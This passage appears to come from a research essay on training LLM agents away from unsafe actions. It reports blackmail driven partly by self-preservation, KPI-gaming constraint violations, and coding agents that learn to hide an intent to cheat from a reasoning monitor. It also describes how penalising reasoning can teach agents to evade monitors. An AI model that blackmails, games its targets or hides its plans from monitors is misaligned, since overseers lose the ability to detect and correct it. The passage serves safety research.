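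In a small study of office agents, training on the first seriously unsafe action in each run did not reduce serious violations. Uyar's *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on scenarios from ODCV-Bench (*Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*), which has 40 cases where a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In 384 training runs, the model produced only 36 serious violations, from which Uyar made 72 pairs. After training on these pairs, serious violations in the 48 test runs rose from three to six, and the model no longer met any of its performance targets.

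Those counts are too small to show that training on the first unsafe step is harmful. Uyar attributes the result to the lack of data. The safe actions were also templates rather than text the model wrote, which may have made them less effective, as with the hand-written thoughts in the blackmail scenario. The study does show how few examples an agent may provide when it rarely misbehaves.

The last option is to train on every step that raised the risk. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with agents that search for information. It pairs safe and unsafe responses at the first risky step, at later risky steps and at the final answer. This reduced harmful answers more than training on the final answer alone. But a step can raise the risk without being a mistake. Reading the inbox makes it possible to blackmail Johnson, yet the user asked the agent to read it. Training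 should therefore penalize only steps where the agent had a better alternative that still served the task.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) points out that a single score for a whole run may treat an agent that refuses immediately the same as one that opens a sensitive page before stopping.

### Harmless steps that add up

Sometimes no single step is a mistake. Suppose an outsider asks a hospital's agent about an anonymous patient in a published study. The outsider asks for the patient's age, then postcode, then occupation. The three answers together may fit only one person, even though each fits thousands.

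This is a joint cause, like the recipient and attachment of the payroll email, but spread over several calls. If the earlier answers are in the agent's context, the developers can treat the third answer like the `dropdb` command, penalising it when the first two are present and training the agent to give it when they are missing. But if the requests arrive in separate sessions, the third looks exactly like a harmless request, so the agent can't learn to tell them apart, whatever token mask the developers use. To prevent the disclosure, they need a record that links the sessions.

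Shen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when agents broke a harmful request into innocent-looking searches. Across two models, an average of 39.7% of the agents' answers to harmful requests were harmful. Filtering out unsafe searches one at a time lowered this to 32.0%, and their training lowered it to 16.3%. Some answers were harmful even when a judge had rated every search safe.

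A bias can also build up gradually within the agent's own reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions and a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 traces in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the first part of each trace. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually without a large jump at any one sentence. A rollout search for a pivotal token would find little in such a trace, even though the reasoning as a whole changed the answer.

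### Penalising the reasoning

Plans had a large effect on blackmail, but applying a negative loss to them could teach the agent to stop writing the plan and still send the email. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes cheating that is visible in a model's reasoning from cheating hidden behind a plausible but false explanation. Penalizing the text could turn the first kind into the second.

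Suppose an agent blackmails someone in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and training then makes written plans for blackmail much rarer. Two very different agents could result:

| Agent | Blackmail with a written plan | Blackmail without one | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After training, if it gives up the plan | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| After training, if it only stops writing the plan | 8 | 92 | 100 |

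A monitor that reads only the reasoning would report the same improvement in both cases. The last agent is worse than the original because it does as much harm and the monitor misses most of it.

*Thought Branches* offers indirect evidence that this can happen. Models blackmailed Johnson about as often without their statements on self-preservation, and the professor's hint influenced answers in traces that never mentioned it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty directly in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They penalised a coding agent when a monitor detected in its reasoning an intention to cheat. After enough training, the agent hid the intention but still often cheated.

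One reply is to penalise only the agent's actions, so that its reasoning remains useful for monitoring. Uyar's judge works this way, scoring what the agent did and ignoring what the agent said it would do. An agent can't avoid such a penalty by rewording its reasoning.

However, if the plan to threaten Johnson stays in the context, penalising only the tokens of the email trains the agent to plan one thing and do another, as with the disk-cleaning agent, and makes its reasoning less reliable. The developers can avoid this by going back to a point before the plan and letting the agent write new reasoning and a new action. They then choose the safe examples by their actions alone, without rewarding or penalising particular thoughts.

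The training loss on those examples can still include the reasoning, so the agent learns both the safe action and the thoughts that led to it. This doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, because an agent may behave safely for reasons it doesn't write down. But it avoids directly rewarding the agent for hiding a plan it still carries out.
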